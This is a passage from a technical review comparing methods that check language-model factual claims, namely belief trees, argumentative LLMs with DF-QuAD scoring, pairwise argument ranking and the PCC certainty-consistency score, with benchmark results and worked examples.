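The full method may avoid some of these problems by letting the model choose between premises and corrections for each claim. Premises suit general principles, and corrections suit names, dates and quantities. In the tests limited to one of the two, the model had to use it for every claim, so the results may underestimate how well premises work on the claims they suit.

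### Three belief trees

The paper's appendix contains three trees that show how the kinds of claims work in practice. The first starts from a false sentence about the historian Adiele Afigbo in the biography data. GPT-3.5 gave high scores to the sentence and all three of its sub-claims, so splitting the sentence would not have been enough to detect the error. For the sub-claim that gave the date of his death, the correction step produced three other dates.

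GPT-3.5's direct confidence in the three new versions was 0.97, 0.91 and 0.88, so the model was highly confident in four incompatible dates. Only comparing the scores showed that it did not know the answer. If the original four scores were all at least 0.9, the three corrections would lower the root's probability from 0.86 to 0.44, ignoring any claims generated below the other two sub-claims.

Premises mattered more in the second tree, which concerns a FELM statement about the freezing point of water. The model scored the whole statement highly but gave a low score to one of its two sub-claims. It gave the other a high score, but then wrote two premises that contradicted it and scored those highly too. Asking the same question repeatedly might not have revealed this conflict, because it is between different claims about how water behaves.

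The change is modest, however, and leaves the statement near the middle of the scale rather than clearly rejected. If "high" means at least 0.9 and "low" means below 0.2, the sub-claims lower the root's probability to 0.59 and the premises lower it to 0.49. The statement would still move down a ranked list, and AUROC measures how well statements are ranked.

The third tree shows BTProp failing on a FactCheckGPT statement, labeled true in the dataset, that the adoption of Linux is limited compared with Windows and macOS. The model wrote two reasonable premises about how widely people use Linux and gave both high scores. BTProp treated these premises as contradicting the statement and lowered its probability. If the statement and both premises all scored 0.9 or above, the statement's resulting probability would be 0.47.

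Hou and colleagues suggest that the statement is too vague, because it could refer to personal computers, where Linux is rare, or to cloud computing, where it is common. The premises and the statement can therefore all be true. The model's scores were reasonable, and the error came from treating the premises and the statement as contradictory. More premises of the same kind would have made the result worse.

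### Does splitting claims help in other studies?

Most research on splitting statements into sub-claims gives the checker documents to compare each sub-claim with, whereas in BTProp the model relies on what it has learned. The choice between judging a whole statement once and judging its parts separately is the same in both cases, and the results of these studies are mixed.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that the benefit of splitting a text into parts depends on the strength of the checker and the length of the text. They retrieved evidence for each part and combined the scores. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported texts. On single claims from Wikipedia, the best of three splitting methods raised the balanced accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%. A stronger checker, MiniCheck,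 scored 80.0% without splitting, and all three methods lowered that to between 71.1% and 76.8%.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues joined sentences from chatbot answers into longer texts and controlled how many parts each text was split into. For a single sentence, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and 0.85 with nine parts. For a text of five sentences, it was 0.75 without splitting, 0.86 with three or four parts, and 0.79 with nine. Shorter claims are easier to check, but each extra part adds another chance of a mistake in splitting or retrieval. If this explains the results, splitting short segments like those in FELM-Science would help little.

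Some of the mistakes come from how statements are split. A split can drop the relation between two parts, leave a pronoun unclear, or divide a simple fact into redundant pieces. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for such errors and redo the splits, one method's balanced accuracy on FELM's world-knowledge questions rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. Without splitting, it was 65.3%, which is 7.4 points higher than with the original splits and 1.7 points lower than with the corrected ones.

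Two other studies found little benefit from splitting claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested whether claims conflicted with a supplied document. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's results and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while costing two to four times as much. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made models worse at checking numerical claims, mainly because some sub-questions were about side issues and led the model's reasoning away from the claim.

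The positive results tend to involve complex text or evidence matched closely to each sub-claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports better accuracy on all five benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter model. The gain was 25.8 percentage points on SciFact, which contains complex scientific claims, but only 0.2 on FEVER, whose claims are simple. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when each sub-claim has its own evidence and the verdicts on the sub-claims are reliable. Splitting made no difference or made results worse when the verdicts were noisy or the evidence was gathered only for the claim as a whole.

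Splitting can also change which errors a detector makes. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, looked for conflicts between news summaries and their source articles. An NLI model that compared each whole summary with its article found 51.7% of the faulty summaries, with a precision of 83%. Their system, which checks each claim separately and flags a summary if any claim fails, found at least 96%, but its precision was only 58% to 64%. The system also split the articles into pieces of several sizes, so we can't attribute the whole difference to splitting the summaries.

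BTProp's poor result with sub-claims alone is therefore not unusual. Splitting tends not to help when the sub-claims have no separate evidence, when the scores on them are unreliable, or when the text is short, and all three are true of BTProp.

### Combining the scores of sub-claims

Even with accurate scores for the parts, a system needs a rule for combining them. Multiplication, the obvious choice if the parts are independent, can score a detailed true answer lower than a short false one, because ten sub-claims at 0.95 each give only 0.60.

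*Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2026) reports this problem in a system that answers multiple-choice questions by splitting each option into parts and scoring them against retrieved evidence. Multiplying the scores penalised answers with more parts. Averaging them avoided this, but didn't penalise an answer enough for one or two very weak parts. Giving GPT-4o all the parts and scores and letting it choose worked best. Its accuracy was 95.6% on science questions, compared with 87.7% for multiplication, and 68.8% on questions about television clips, compared with 65.5% for averaging.

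GPT-4o correctly answered 96.0% of a similar set of science questions without splitting, so the comparison is no evidence that splitting made the answers more accurate. Sanders and Van Durme value their method partly because it shows which evidence supports each part.

BTProp has the opposite bias to multiplication. The earlier calculation showed that a root with one doubtful sub-claim becomes more probable as the number of accepted sub-claims grows. A long sentence with a single wrong detail could therefore go undetected, and such sentences are common in fluent machine-written text.

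King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) compared these rules directly in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*. Their task was to judge from a record of an AI agent's actions whether it had completed a job, such as fixing a software bug. A model, Qwen3.8-27B, split "the agent succeeded" into necessary conditions and scored each one. They combined the same scores in several ways, including BTProp's method with emission probabilities learned from labelled examples.

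| Rule for combining scores | Office tasks, AUROC | Office tasks, calibration error | Coding tasks, AUROC | Coding tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| BTProp's method | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Lowest score | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

BTProp's method ranked outcomes about as well as multiplying the scores did, and was better calibrated on one set of tasks and worse on the other. On the office tasks, taking the lowest score ranked outcomes better than either method. The experiment used only sub-claims, without premises or corrections, so it doesn't test the whole of BTProp, but it suggests that the elaborate calculation adds little when only sub-claims are available.

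In that study, splitting itself improved AUROC for one model but not the other. When GPT-5.6 Sol stated its confidence in the agent's success directly, its AUROC on three benchmarks was 0.57, 0.50 and 0.54, close to guessing. Scoring the conditions separately and multiplying the scores raised these values to 0.62, 0.67 and 0.65. For Qwen3.8-27B, AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on the first benchmark and hardly changed on the other two. Calibration improved for both models on all three benchmarks, mainly because multiplication lowers scores that were far too high.

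### Cost, and the age of the models

Direct confidence takes one call to the model per statement. For a sentence with three sub-claims, each of which BTProp corrects, the procedure described in the paper takes about 40 calls:

- one to split the sentence
- four to score the sentence and its parts
- three to choose between premises and corrections
- three to write the questions
- fifteen to answer the questions
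- fifteen to rewrite the sub-claims.

The NLI model also compares each of the 15 corrections with its parent in both directions. SelfCheckGPT needs 20 comparisons per sentence, plus 20 sampled passages shared by all sentences in the text.

Hou and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main limitation of their method and note that it grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. They also varied the number of samples for SelfCheckGPT on FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT, and for chain of thought on FactCheckGPT only. The baselines improved less and less as samples were added, so taking even more would probably not have closed the gap. Using only corrections would avoid the calls for premises and still provide about half of the gain in AUROC on FELM-Science and two thirds of the gain in AUC-PR.

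Both judge models date from early 2024, and Llama-3-8B was small even then. Newer models know more, which should make both their direct scores and their premises more accurate. They also contradict themselves less often in some tests, such as Potash's, which would leave a belief tree with fewer conflicts to use. These changes work in opposite directions, and the experiments with GPT-3.5 and Llama can't show which matters more. GPT-5.6 Sol's poor direct scores on agent tasks show that a recent model can still leave plenty of room for improvement, at least when it judges whether a long piece of work succeeded rather than whether a single fact is true.

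## Argumentative language models: scoring arguments for and against a claim

Using premises alone, Belief Tree Propagation ranked statements worse than direct confidence did, but its model wrote only supporting premises for any claim it rated true. The argumentative language model (ArgLLM) method prompts a model for one reason for and one reason against every claim. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested two versions. One leaves out the model's direct confidence in the claim and the other starts from it, so comparing them gives a fairly clean measure of what the reasons add.

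### From two arguments to a verdict

The model first writes a short argument supporting the claim and a short argument attacking it. It may reply "N/A" in place of either argument if it finds no convincing one. In a separate call for each argument, the model then states, from 0% to 100%, how confident it is that the argument is compelling. The prompt instructs it to consider both whether the argument is true and how relevant it is to the claim. The score therefore combines what BTProp represents separately with a confidence score and an NLI label, so a true but irrelevant argument should get a low score.

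These numbers are called base scores. The claim has one too, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's direct confidence, stated as a percentage. A formula from 2016 called DF-QuAD (short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) combines them. It first merges all the arguments on one side:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

A single argument keeps its own score, and a side with no arguments gets 0. Let *s* be the merged score for the supporting side, *a* the merged score for the attacking side, and *b* the claim's base score. The final strength of the claim is

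b + (1 − b) × (s − a) if s ≥ a

b − b × (a − s) if a > s

The claim's strength starts at its base score and moves part of the way towards 1 if the support is stronger than the attack, or towards 0 if the attack is stronger. The method returns "true" if the final strength is above 0.5.

One claim in the paper is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that they were once controversial, scores 0.85. The attacking argument, which appeals to the lack of precise historical records, scores 0.70. With a neutral base score, the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, so the verdict is "true". (The paper gives 0.75 for this example, which the formula produces only if the claim's base score is about 0.71. In that case the two arguments moved the claim by just four points.)

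Now suppose the model is 90% confident in a claim, but its attacking argument scores 0.85 and its supporting argument only 0.70. The strength is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.765, and the claim easily survives. To overturn it, the attack has to bring 0.9 × (1 − (a − s)) down to 0.5, which requires

a − s ≥ 1 − 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.44

An attack scored 0.95 would overturn the claim only if the support scored about 0.5 or less. For a claim with a base score of 0.6, the attack needs to outscore the support by only 0.17. The arguments therefore mostly affect claims the model was already unsure about. False claims that the model is confident in are the hardest to overturn, and these are the ones a detector most needs to catch.

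In DF-QuAD, only the difference in strength between the two sides matters, so opposing arguments scored 0.95 and 0.80 have the same effect as opposing arguments scored 0.25 and 0.10. It is not a probability calculation. With a neutral base score and one argument on each side, the formula reduces to checking which argument scored higher.

The tree can also have a second level, where the model writes a supporter and an attacker for each of the first two arguments. Suppose the attack on the Kepler claim has an attacker scored 0.80 and a supporter scored 0.20. The attack's strength falls from 0.70 to 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.28, and the claim's strength rises from 0.575 to 0.785. One level takes five calls to the model and two levels take 13, including the call to score the claim.

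### Accuracy with and without direct confidence

Freedman and colleagues turned questions and answers from three benchmarks into claims. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim covers facts that take several steps to work out, and MedClaim covers medical exam questions about a described patient. Each test set has 250 true and 250 false claims, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. They tested seven models on all three sets and GPT-4o only on MedClaim, for 22 pairs of model and dataset.

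The table shows percent accuracy for trees with one level. The first three columns are averages over the models.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim | MedClaim, GPT-4o only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false question | 72.4 | 66.4 | 63.5 | 85 |
| Stated confidence in the claim | 72.4 | 65.4 | 62.0 | 82 |
| Chain of thought | 74.3 | 67.7 | 65.1 | 85 |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | 66.6 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 74 |
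| ArgLLM, claim starts at stated confidence | 73.6 | 66.1 | 61.3 | 83 |

When the claim started at 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy was lower than with stated confidence alone in 20 of the 22 pairs, equal in one and higher in one, with an average loss of 5.4 percentage points. When the claim started at the model's stated confidence, accuracy was higher than with stated confidence alone in ten pairs, equal in six and lower in six, with an average gain of 0.3 points. No gain or loss in this second setting was larger than four points, and the standard error of a single accuracy figure on 500 claims is about two points.

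GPT-4o was the strongest model in the test. On MedClaim, using only its arguments to judge claims scored eight percentage points lower than using its stated confidence. Combining the two scored one point higher than confidence alone, a gain of about five claims out of 500. Simply asking the model whether each claim was true or false did better than all three methods.

Even the small average gain may come from the choice of prompts. Freedman and colleagues picked the prompts for all methods in a pilot, using Mistral and Mixtral on separate claims from TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim. In the main results, those two models gained on both datasets, by 2.3 points on average. The other 18 model-dataset pairs had six gains, six ties and six losses, with a slightly negative average change. The loss from using only the arguments does not depend on the prompts in this way, because it appeared with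 all nine prompt combinations in the pilot.

A second level of arguments raised average accuracy by about one percentage point when the claim's starting score was 0.5 and lowered it by a little less than one point when the starting score was the model's stated confidence. A second level helped Maieutic Prompting far more, probably by resolving cases where GPT-3 contradicted itself about a reason. An ArgLLM doesn't test whether the model also accepts the negation of an argument.

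The arguments contain information about the claim, since GPT-4o reached 74% using them alone. But the direct score seems to contain most of this information already, as we would expect if the same knowledge, with the same gaps, produces the confidence, the arguments and the scores for the arguments. A model that gives a false claim high confidence can usually write a plausible defence of it and then rate that defence highly.

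Another possible explanation is that DF-QuAD makes too little use of good evidence. Few pairs of arguments may have scores far enough apart to overturn a confident answer, even when the higher-scoring argument supports the correct verdict. The accuracy figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because Freedman and colleagues don't report how often the arguments reversed a verdict or how many of those reversals were correct. It would also help to learn how much weight to give the arguments from labelled claims, instead of fixing it in a formula.

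### Explanations that users can correct

Freedman and colleagues mainly want verdicts that people can explain and contest, with accuracy comparable to that of other prompting methods. The reasoning a model writes out in chain of thought may not be what produced its answer, but anyone with an ArgLLM's arguments and scores can recalculate its verdict by hand.

Users can also change the arguments and their scores. In one example from StrategyClaim, Mixtral's attacking argument scored 0.9 and the method wrongly rejected a true claim. After a user spotted a fallacy in the argument and lowered its score to 0.5, the verdict became "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD such changes never move the claim's strength in the wrong direction. For example, raising a supporting argument's score or adding another supporting argument can't reduce the claim's strength. The proof doesn't guarantee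 the size of the change, so a justified correction may not alter the verdict.

This is an advantage for someone who has to defend a decision, but it helps detect more false statements only if the user knows enough to see what is wrong with an argument. The explanation is also incomplete, because the model gives no reasons for its scores. It is least complete in the more accurate version, where the most influential number is usually the direct confidence, which comes with no argument. The version that relies only on arguments explains its verdicts better but is 5.7 points less accurate on average.

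It is not yet known whether the explanations help people. The researchers listed tests with human users as future work in the original paper and again in 2026. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) turns the method into an interactive system, which should make such tests easier to run.

### How to score an argument

The results could be poor because stated confidence is a bad way to score arguments. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, tested this by replacing stated confidence with three measures of sampling consistency: semantic entropy, Eccentricity and LUQ. The last two use an NLI model to measure how much ten sampled texts agree. The researchers tested 36 configurations, combining three models, the same three datasets, one or two levels of arguments, and both ways of setting the claim's base score.

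Asking the model directly for its confidence in each argument gave the highest accuracy in 25 of the 36 configurations and was never significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. It led the next best method by up to 14.6 points and trailed the best by at most 2.8. LUQ was best or tied for best in ten configurations, and semantic entropy and Eccentricity were best in one each. Asking directly also took the least computation, since the alternatives need many samples and a separate NLI model.

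Zhou and colleagues suggest that sampling methods struggle because arguments are long and often contentious, which makes agreement hard to measure. A more basic problem may be that a claim can have many good arguments for it. If we ask a model for one ten times, the answers may all be different and all be good, whereas different answers about when a person was born are a bad sign.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the sampling methods. Their raw scores don't fall between 0 and 1, so the researchers sorted them into 20 equal groups and spread the groups evenly over that range, which may have distorted the scores. The researchers also used fairly small models (the strongest was GPT-4o mini) and ran each configuration only once.

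The study also corrected a mistake in the original prompt for attacking arguments, which instructed the model to answer only if there was some chance that the claim was *true*. A model that was sure a claim was false could therefore have left out its best attack. But this mistake doesn't explain the poor results. With one level of arguments and the claim at 0.5, GPT-4o mini scored 75%, 65% and 64% on the three datasets with the corrected prompt, and 74%, 66% and 62% with the original. Its stated confidence in the claims had scored higher, at 79%, 74% and 71%.

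### MArgE: arguments from several models

If a model's arguments repeat what its direct score already reflects, arguments from other models might add information. In *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each write up to three arguments about a claim. The system merges the arguments into one tree, GPT-4o mini scores each one, and DF-QuAD calculates the result. The table gives percent accuracy on new test sets from the same three collections. For each model on its own, it shows the better of direct questioning and chain of thought.

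| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best small model alone | 71.0 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini also scores the claim | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| The same with two levels of arguments | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

Accuracy again depends most on whether the claim has its own score. Having GPT-4o mini score the claim as well as the arguments raised accuracy by an average of 13 points across all configurations. Without that score, MArgE was 9 to 18 points worse than asking GPT-4o mini directly.

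With the score, MArgE beat GPT-4o mini by 3.5 points on TruthfulClaim and by up to one point on StrategyClaim, but lost by at least 2.7 points on MedClaim. Ng and colleagues suggest that the small models lacked the medical knowledge to write useful arguments. The gain on TruthfulClaim is the best evidence so far that arguments can improve on a direct answer, but part of it could come from a change of prompt. To score a claim, GPT-4o mini chose one of five labels from "true" to "false", while its own result in the table came from a different prompt. The comparison doesn't include a run with the five labels and no arguments, so it can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the arguments.

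The arguments also depend on the small models' direct judgements. Two of the three models are prompted to decide whether the claim is likely to be true and then argue mostly for that side, so the number of arguments on each side works partly as a vote. This is a reasonable way to pool several models' opinions, but any benefit comes from their verdicts as well as their reasons.

DF-QuAD also responds less to each argument as the tree gets wider. If five supporting and four attacking arguments all score 0.8, their combined scores are 0.9997 and 0.9984, which almost cancel out and leave the claim near its original score. With many good arguments on both sides, that original score decides the verdict. Merging similar arguments from different models reduces this effect and stops paraphrases from counting twice, but it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average.

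Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with a debate in which two small models argue opposite sides and GPT-4o mini picks the winner. MArgE with two levels beat every version of the debate on StrategyClaim and MedClaim. On MedClaim, the best version of the debate scored 66.4%, almost ten points lower than GPT-4o mini scored on its own, so reading weaker models' arguments can make a stronger model's verdicts worse.

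### ART: comparing arguments in pairs

An ArgLLM scores each argument separately, so a model that rates almost everything at 0.8 gives the formula little to work with. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, have a judge model compare every supporting argument with every attacking one and pick the stronger of each pair. A standard method for ranking players from match results, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the outcomes into a strength θ for each argument, such that

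P(argument *i* beats argument *j*) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

The strengths of all arguments about a claim add up to 1. ART averages each argument's θ with its separate score and passes the result to a formula equivalent to DF-QuAD.

In the main experiment, there was one argument on each side, so the winner gets a θ of 1 and the loser 0. If both arguments started at 0.7, they end up at 0.85 and 0.35, and a claim that started at 0.5 rises to 0.75 if the argument for it wins or falls to 0.25 if the argument against it wins. The losing argument can never finish ahead, whatever the separate scores, so the judge's choice settles the verdict on any claim that starts at 0.5. The judge is prompted to choose the stronger argument "with regard to the statement's truth", which is close to deciding whether the statement is true.

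This worked better than using separate scores. The table shows percent accuracy when the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B performed every step itself.

| Llama 3.3 70B | MedClaim | StrategyClaim | TruthfulClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 76.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| ArgLLM | 67.7 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| ART | 69.0 | 75.8 | 79.4 |

ART recovers much of what the ArgLLM loses on two of the datasets, but asking the model directly still works better on all three. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that ART consistently outperforms direct prompting, but they base this on a different comparison, in which smaller models write the arguments and the 70B model judges them. In that comparison, ART beats the small models' direct answers in 11 of 12 cases. However, the judge has far more knowledge than the models that write the arguments, and none of the 12 results is as accurate as the judge's direct answers.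 Someone who can run the 70B model would get more accurate answers by asking it about the claim directly.

When the small models judged their own arguments, ART beat their direct answers in seven of the 12 cases and did worse in five, with an average gain of 0.2 points. These results closely match the ArgLLM results.

Adding a second level made ART much worse. Accuracy fell in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the 70B model dropped from 75.8% to 58.2% on StrategyClaim. The comparisons give nearly all-or-nothing results, which may explain the decline. For example, the supporting argument might win at the first level with a strength of 0.85, against 0.35 for the attacking argument. If the supporting argument then loses its own second-level comparison by 0.5 and the attacking argument wins its own by the same margin, their strengths become 0.43 and 0.68, so two comparisons between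 minor arguments reverse the most important one.

### Training the model that scores the arguments

None of the systems so far use language models trained to score arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, trained Qwen3-8B for this task. Labelling the quality of thousands of arguments would be slow and subjective, so they used only labels for the claims. During training, the model scores all the arguments about a claim, and DF-QuAD calculates the claim's strength from those scores. Training reduces the error, measured as the squared difference between that strength and the claim's label (1 for true, 0 for false, 0.5 for uncertain). Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, standard training methods can trace this error back to each argument's score.

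The claim always starts with a strength of 0.5, so the verdict depends entirely on the arguments. The model can write any number of arguments on each side. A final strength of at least 2/3 means "true", at most 1/3 means "false", and anything between means "uncertain". One test set, TFU, has 750 claims split equally between the three labels. The other has 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking collection. The table gives percent accuracy on TFU and balanced accuracy on AVeriTeC, where the labels are unevenly distributed.

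| Qwen3-8B | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 63.5 | 45.4 |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled claims | 65.9 | 44.6 |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement learning | 59.2 | 48.5 |
| Arguments all scored 0.5 | 55.5 | 40.5 |
| Arguments with stated confidence | 58.5 | 40.6 |
| Arguments with a trained scorer | 67.7 | 46.0 |

Without training, the arguments again did worse than a direct answer. When every argument gets the same score of 0.5, the verdict depends only on the number of arguments on each side. This worked almost as well as using the model's own scores, which added three points on TFU and almost nothing on AVeriTeC. The prompt lets the model write as many arguments as it considers correct, so the count already reflects its assessment of the claim.

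After training, the scorer in the last row, which did best on separate validation claims, slightly outperformed the untrained direct answer on both test sets. It scored 1.8 points above the best directly trained model on TFU and 2.5 points below the best on AVeriTeC. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so the results are best read as a tie. The scorer still did better than earlier argument-only methods, and users can recalculate its verdict from the explanation it gives.

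The result on TFU may depend on help from a stronger model, because the scorer learned from arguments written by GPT-5. Scorers trained on Qwen's own arguments reached only 59%. With another model, Gemma-4-E4B, the best trained scorer did worse than direct answers, achieving 51.7% against 52.4% on TFU and 40.4% against 44.4% on AVeriTeC. Training Qwen to write better arguments, rather than score them, helped by only 0.6 and 2.0 points.

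The scorer may also have learned to judge the claim directly and give high scores to every argument on one side, because it reads the claim with each argument and its training rewards correct verdicts on claims. Consistent with this, training lowered the rank correlation between the scores and the intended order of argument quality from 0.88 to 0.71 for the scorer that was most accurate on TFU. Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in the synthetic data may be partly responsible.

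Additional training on ranked and paraphrased arguments raised the correlation to 0.92. Accuracy on TFU then fell to 58.4% with DF-QuAD but was 68.0% with a different formula for combining the scores. So scoring arguments well doesn't have to reduce accuracy, although accuracy varies a lot with details of the set-up.

### Keeping the direct answer

Qnt-Arg, a more recent system from *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), keeps the language model's direct answer and adds arguments to it. It starts with a score for the candidate answer and rates each argument separately from its link to that answer. Qnt-Arg was 78.4% accurate on 2,186 yes-or-no decisions from six debate datasets, compared with 74.4% for the language model's direct answers, 77.0% for a second direct baseline, and at most 65.7% for an ArgLLM.

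When the answer started at a neutral 0.5 instead, accuracy fell to 74.8%, almost the same as asking the model directly. Merging the two ratings into one, as ArgLLMs do, lowered accuracy less, to 76.7%. Separating an argument's truth from its relevance, as in BTProp, therefore seems useful. But the datasets include court cases and decisions about deleting Wikipedia articles, where the task is to weigh reasons for and against. For a date or a place of birth, there may be little to weigh beyond whether the model remembers it correctly.

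## Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency: explaining a claim under opposite assumptions

Like argumentative language models, Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency (PCC) collects explanations for and against a claim, but it checks only whether they contradict each other, not how strong they are. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to estimate how far to trust a model's verdict and to decide whether to search for outside evidence. PCC gets the verdict by asking the model directly and uses the explanations only to adjust the confidence in it, whereas the earlier Maieutic Prompting derived its verdict from explanations for both answers.

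### The two signals

The first signal, certainty, comes from a prompt that asks whether a statement is accurate and tells the model to return only "True" or "False". PCC adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "True" to get p_T, does the same for "False" to get p_F, and calculates

certainty = |p_T − p_F|

Certainty measures how far direct confidence is from the middle of the scale. If the probabilities of the two verdicts add up to 1, a direct confidence of 0.9 and one of 0.1 both give a certainty of 0.8.

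The one exception is that certainty is 1 if the two most probable tokens stand for the same verdict. This rule can overstate certainty when a model splits its probability between spellings. With 0.30 on "True", 0.25 on "true", 0.24 on "False" and 0.21 on "false", the model is nearly undecided, but its certainty is 1 instead of 0.10.

For the second signal, the model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and the same number on the assumption that it is false. An NLI model compares every explanation from one side with every explanation from the other, in both directions, and

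consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

The paper combines the two signals "harmonically", which presumably means the ordinary harmonic mean:

PCC score = 2 × certainty × consistency / (certainty + consistency)

The harmonic mean is low if either signal is low. A certainty of 0.95 and a consistency of 0.10 give only 0.18.

### Sydney under both assumptions

Wang and colleagues also use the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A knowledgeable model told to assume the claim is true might still answer that the capital is Canberra. It gives the same answer when told to assume the claim is false, so the two explanations agree. If the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "False" and 0.06 to "True", and the average probability of contradiction is 0.10, then certainty is 0.84, consistency is 0.90 and the PCC score is 0.87.

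The model gets this high score because it refuses to argue for the false claim. If it instead followed the instruction and wrote that Sydney is the capital and the seat of parliament, the NLI model might assign a probability of, say, 0.98 to a contradiction. Consistency would then fall to 0.02 and the PCC score to 0.04, although the model's knowledge of the answer and its verdict would be the same.

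| Behaviour | Told to assume the claim is true | Told to assume it is false | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer and resists the false assumption | The capital is Canberra, not Sydney | The capital is Canberra | High |
| Knows the answer but follows both instructions | Sydney is the capital | The capital is Canberra | Low |
| Avoids the question | Sydney is Australia's largest city | Sydney is best known for its harbour | High |
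| Firmly believes the false claim | Sydney is the capital | Sydney is in fact the capital | High |

The third row shows that the formula penalises contradiction but not irrelevance, so unrelated explanations count as consistent. The paper's own example of an uncertain model has a similar problem. In one explanation, people often mistake Sydney for the capital. In the other, Canberra is the capital, although Sydney is culturally significant. Wang and colleagues say that such hedging weakens consistency, but the two explanations are compatible, so the formula should give them a high score.

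### Does knowledge make a model resist?

PCC relies on the idea that a model that has learned the answer will keep giving it under either assumption, while a model that has learned little about the claim will explain whichever assumption it is given and so contradict itself. PCC doesn't test whether a false assumption produces a less coherent explanation. Swapping the two sets of explanations leaves the consistency score unchanged, so the score cannot show which assumption led to the less coherent explanations.

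That link is weak if a model can argue well for either side, as GPT-4o, one of the models in the PCC experiments, often can. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had it write reasons for and against both a correct and a wrong answer to each of 100 commonsense questions. OpenAI models rated the answers for plausibility from 1 to 5. On the half of the questions that came from the CommonsenseQA benchmark, a reason against the correct answer lowered its rating by 1.74 points on average, and a reason for the wrong answer raised its rating by 1.03. With reasons on both sides, the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers shrank from 2.06 points to 1.27. Human ratings also fell by 1.08 points for the correct answers and rose by 0.45 for the wrong ones.

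For a question about where someone without a car could listen to talk radio in private, the correct answer was a bedroom. GPT-4o's argument for this answer was that a bedroom is a private space, and its argument against it was that people in many households share bedrooms. An NLI model would probably label these arguments as contradictory, and PCC would then give a correct answer low consistency. The problem is probably smaller for plain facts, such as the name of a capital, because they leave less room for argument than commonsense questions.

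If a model generates equally good arguments for both sides of every claim, consistency is always low and no longer separates right verdicts from wrong ones. This mostly leads to unnecessary searches. It is more dangerous when a model supports the same false belief under both assumptions, because the consistency score is then high.

A related experiment suggests that arguing both sides does not by itself make a model better calibrated. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had ten models argue for "True", then for "False", and then give a verdict with a stated confidence. The task was to detect conflicts with a supplied document, not false statements. Arguing both sides changed average calibration error by at most 0.2 percentage points, while a warning in the prompt that the model had been overconfident in the past lowered the error by about four points. PCC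 uses a separate classifier to compare the arguments, so any benefit would have to come from that comparison.

### Consistency alone does as well as the combination

Wang and colleagues measured calibration on three sets of claims. They took 187 expert-written scientific claims from SciFact and 190 claims from HoVER that each require four facts from Wikipedia. The third set, FELM-WK, is the world-knowledge part of FELM and the only one with claims generated by language models. The table shows expected calibration error averaged over GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-7B.

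| Score | SciFact | FELM-WK | HoVER | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.313 | 0.285 | 0.420 | 0.339 |
| Certainty alone | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.390 | 0.321 |
| Consistency alone | 0.212 | 0.227 | 0.254 | 0.231 |
| Combination | 0.201 | 0.214 | 0.274 | 0.230 |

Combining certainty and consistency gave a lower error than stated confidence in all 15 pairs of model and dataset. According to the appendix, the combination had the lowest error of all four scores in nearly all settings, but in the appendix's figures this is true of only five of the 15. Consistency alone was best in nine, and certainty alone in one. Adding certainty to consistency lowered the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash on every dataset, but for the other four models, consistency alone was slightly better on average.

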